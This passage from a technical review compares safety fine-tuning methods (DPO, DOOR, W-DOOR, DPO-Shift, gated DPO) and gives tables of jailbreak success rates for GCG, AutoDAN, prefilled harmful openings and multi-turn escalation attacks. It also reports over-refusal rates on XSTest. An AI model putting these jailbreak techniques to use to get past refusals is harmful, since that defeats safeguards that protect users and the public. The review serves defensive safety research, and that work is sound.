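where each $e$ is 1 for the named reply and 0 elsewhere. (Zhao and colleagues drop a factor of two and print a slightly different last term.) At the start $W$ is 1 and the last term vanishes. As the harmful reply fades, $W$ approaches 0 and every other reply gets a downward push in proportion to its probability. The model's favorite unseen harmful reply would then get the strongest one. This protection comes from raising the refusal, though, so it isn't a case of suppression spreading from one harmful text to another.

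In the refusal training, Zhao and colleagues put the first few tokens of a harmful reply after the prompt, varying the number at random, and train the model to continue with a refusal. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn a reply into a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them as the tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns a much higher probability than the original model does. Both versions also train on ordinary instructions to protect the model's general ability.

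They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on prompts from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, a smaller set of harmful instructions. A copy of the model, fine-tuned to comply, wrote the harmful replies. The tests used held-out SORRY-Bench prompts and also HarmBench, which supplied no training data. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | GCG | AutoDAN | Conversation of several turns |
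|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches for prompts that jailbreak a model. In the last column, the attacker gradually leads a conversation from harmless topics to a harmful request.

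DOOR is refusal training plus an NPO term, which cut the success of GCG and AutoDAN by about a third. In Gemma, however, the term cut GCG's success from 15.6% to 10.6%, made little difference to AutoDAN, and slightly raised the success of attacks that use long conversations, from 50.5% to 52.5%. So suppression carried over to unseen attacks, but much less than in the ripple effect study, where the same kind of term stopped most of the jailbreaks that refusal training had let through. The refusal training in that study contained no harmful openings. Training on such openings teaches a model to stop in the middle of a harmful reply, and suppression probably achieved mostly the same thing in that study.

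Zhao and colleagues also measured displacement on safety data. They placed a harmful opening after the prompt and computed the likelihood of the refusal that should follow. After DPO, the refusal's tokens were less likely in that position than before any safety training. DPO still reduced the success of three of the four attacks, so a preferred response can become less likely after a harmful opening while the model becomes safer overall.

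None of the trained models handled long conversations well. Circuit Breaker, an older method that disrupts internal representations, did much better on long conversations in Llama (a 21.3% failure rate) and on GCG (4.5%), but it failed 33.8% of the time when the attacker supplied a harmful opening. DOOR barely changed general ability, and the model still refused about 41% of XSTest questions, compared with 45.6% after DPO.

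### Easing the push on texts that are already unlikely

Three methods are designed to reduce the squeezing effect, and their results also show what happens to other texts when training lowers the likelihood of rejected responses less strongly.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected half of the DPO loss by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y^+) - f\,\beta\,\Delta(y^-)\big)$$

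They prove that, after one step from the same starting point, the preferred response ends up more likely than under DPO if the gradients of the two responses' log-likelihoods point in similar directions. For Llama 3 8B, this condition held for 71.4% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. However, the gap between the two responses is smaller. As $f$ decreased, both responses kept more of their probability, but the model ranked fewer test pairs correctly. With $f = 0.95$, the perplexity of preferred test responses was 4.5, against 19.0 after DPO. Scores on MT-Bench rose from 6.51 to 6.74 at $f = 0.9$ but fell to 6.44 at 0.95, and these changes look like noise.

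Yang and colleagues tested only general quality, and their theorem gives no clear reason to push down less on harmful responses in safety training. A refusal and a harmful answer share little wording, so their gradients may point in opposite directions. In that case, the theorem implies that $f$ above 1 would both widen the gap and raise the likelihood of the preferred response. Yang and colleagues note this but advise checking the pairs before trying it. On UltraFeedback, where the pairs are similar, $f = 1.05$ made the model produce unreadable text.

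In his 2025 thesis, Ren describes a remedy that he and Sutherland call "extend". Before DPO, the model is trained in the ordinary way on both the preferred and the rejected replies, so the rejected replies start out fairly likely. The likelihood of other replies then fell more slowly during DPO, and a judge model preferred the resulting answers. A developer who used this method for safety would first have to train the model to comply with harmful requests, then rely on DPO to undo that compliance, including on requests outside the training data. Ren's experiments used general chat data and don't test whether DPO would do this.

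*Gradient-Gated DPO* (May 2026) adjusts the push separately for each pair. It multiplies the rejected term by a gate:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, so $1/s$ is the perplexity. The gate is fully open at a perplexity of 5, falls to 8% at a perplexity of 20, and never goes below 0.7%. A second version uses only the least likely tenth of the tokens, and its gate never falls below 44%.

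Closing the gate also keeps the loss pushing up the preferred response. Suppose the rejected response's log-likelihood has fallen by 26, the preferred response's hasn't changed, and $\beta = 0.1$. Under DPO, the push on both responses has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.07, because the loss treats the pair as nearly learned. With the first gate almost closed, the loss ignores most of that fall, so the push on the preferred response is still about 0.5, while the push on the rejected one is 0.003.

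The paper compares these methods on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. The figures are changes in log-likelihood:

| Training | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| "Extend", then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

Under plain DPO, unrelated replies lost as much probability as the rejected ones. Because the suppression spread to nearly everything in this small model, it can't show whether the model had learned what the rejected replies had in common. Gating limited most of the drop to the rejected reply and replies similar to it. DPO-Shift and "extend" helped much less here than in the papers that introduced them. The difference may come from the model, because squeezing varied widely between models. On the same data, DPO lowered the preferred responses by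 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

It is unclear whether gating would improve safety. The paper's only test of behavior compared answers to 30 general prompts, and judges preferred the gated models' answers 52% to 69% of the time. A gate that closes at a perplexity of about 10 would stop far below the perplexities above 1,000 that DPO reached with Vicuna and Mistral in the ripple effect study, where some jailbreaks still worked. Some of the collateral suppression that gating removes may have made those models resistant. A test on harmful requests could settle this, ideally one that tracks both unseen harmful replies and unrelated harmless ones.

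Other work agrees on the cause but proposes different fixes. Cho and colleagues cap the influence of the rejected response. In their toy network, this kept the preferred response's probability high, while under DPO it fell to zero along with the rejected one's. Adding a supervised term to DPO also kept it high. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes a training method that penalizes steep curvature. These analyses concern the preferred response's likelihood, and a loss that keeps it high does not necessarily make unseen harmful responses rarer.

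### Where the safety pairs come from

Pairs can also differ in who wrote them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, always with the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and changed only the source of the replies. All six had first had ordinary training on general and safety data. Afterwards the models answered 100 requests from AdvBench, a different dataset, and GPT-4o counted the most harmful replies:

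| Model | GPT-4o's reply preferred, model's own rejected | Best and worst from 11 models | The dataset's human-labeled pairs | Best and worst of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

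A reward model chose the best and worst replies. On general benchmarks the sources made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained with GPT-4o writing every preferred reply learned to imitate surface features of its writing instead of learning to be safe. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell preferred replies from rejected ones nearly perfectly. In their data, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. But they couldn't identify the feature the models relied on. In a related setting, where people's chosen replies were preferred over the model's own, the harmful rate was 51%. Matching the replies' lengths changed it to 49%, cleaning up their formatting to 60%, and matching their relevance to 53%.

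A simpler flaw in the data could explain much of the first column. The rejected reply there is whatever the model wrote, and a model with some safety training will often have written something safe. DPO then suppresses a safe reply, as it did in the refusal-training experiment. The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth columns, since a reward model picked the pairs in both. The model's own replies still did better for all six models, by 2 to 15 points. With only 100 requests per model, the gaps of 2 or 3 points for Qwen2 and the two Mistral models are within the noise, but the gaps of 14 and 15 points for the Llama models are clearer. The comparison also leaves out the models before DPO, so it can't show whether the worst pairs made them less safe or merely failed to help.

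Training on pairs of replies that the model wrote itself had backfired for Razin and colleagues, who drew two samples per prompt and usually got two refusals. Choosing the safest and most harmful replies from a larger set of samples makes it much more likely that one is safe and the other harmful. Here too, the difference between the two replies seems to matter more than who wrote them.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, chose pairs from a still larger pool. For each prompt they drew 50 replies from the model being trained, then scored each for helpfulness and for harm. The preferred response was the one that best combined safety with helpfulness, and the rejected one was the most harmful. The comparison runs used the labeled pairs that come with PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested both on AdvBench, then trained the models further on ordinary instructions and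 tested again:

| Model | Pairs | Harmful replies after DPO | After further ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Dataset | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| | Model's own | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | Dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| | Model's own | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | Dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| | Model's own | 58.1% | 84.4% |

The starting model made far more difference than the pairs. An Alpaca model had written the dataset's replies, so the Alpaca run trained on text close to its own writing, yet it ended up the least safe of the three. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn safety best from their own words.

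In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed sentence, either a refusal or a fluent sentence about something unrelated. After roughly 100 steps, the model gave that sentence almost word for word on harmful prompts it had never seen. The unrelated sentence generalized as easily as the refusal. A model can thus learn to recognize harmful questions without training on harmful replies, so tests on plain new questions reveal little about the effect of lowering the likelihood of those replies.

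Safety learned from stock refusals also didn't last. Stock refusals tend to have a low probability under the original model, and training on low-probability replies was associated with a greater loss of safety in later training (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting, and 0.28 when the settings were pooled). Safety lasted better, but not well, when the replies explained what was wrong with the particular request. The best version for Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies to 35% of AdvBench requests after safety training and to 61% after further training on 10,000 ordinary examples.
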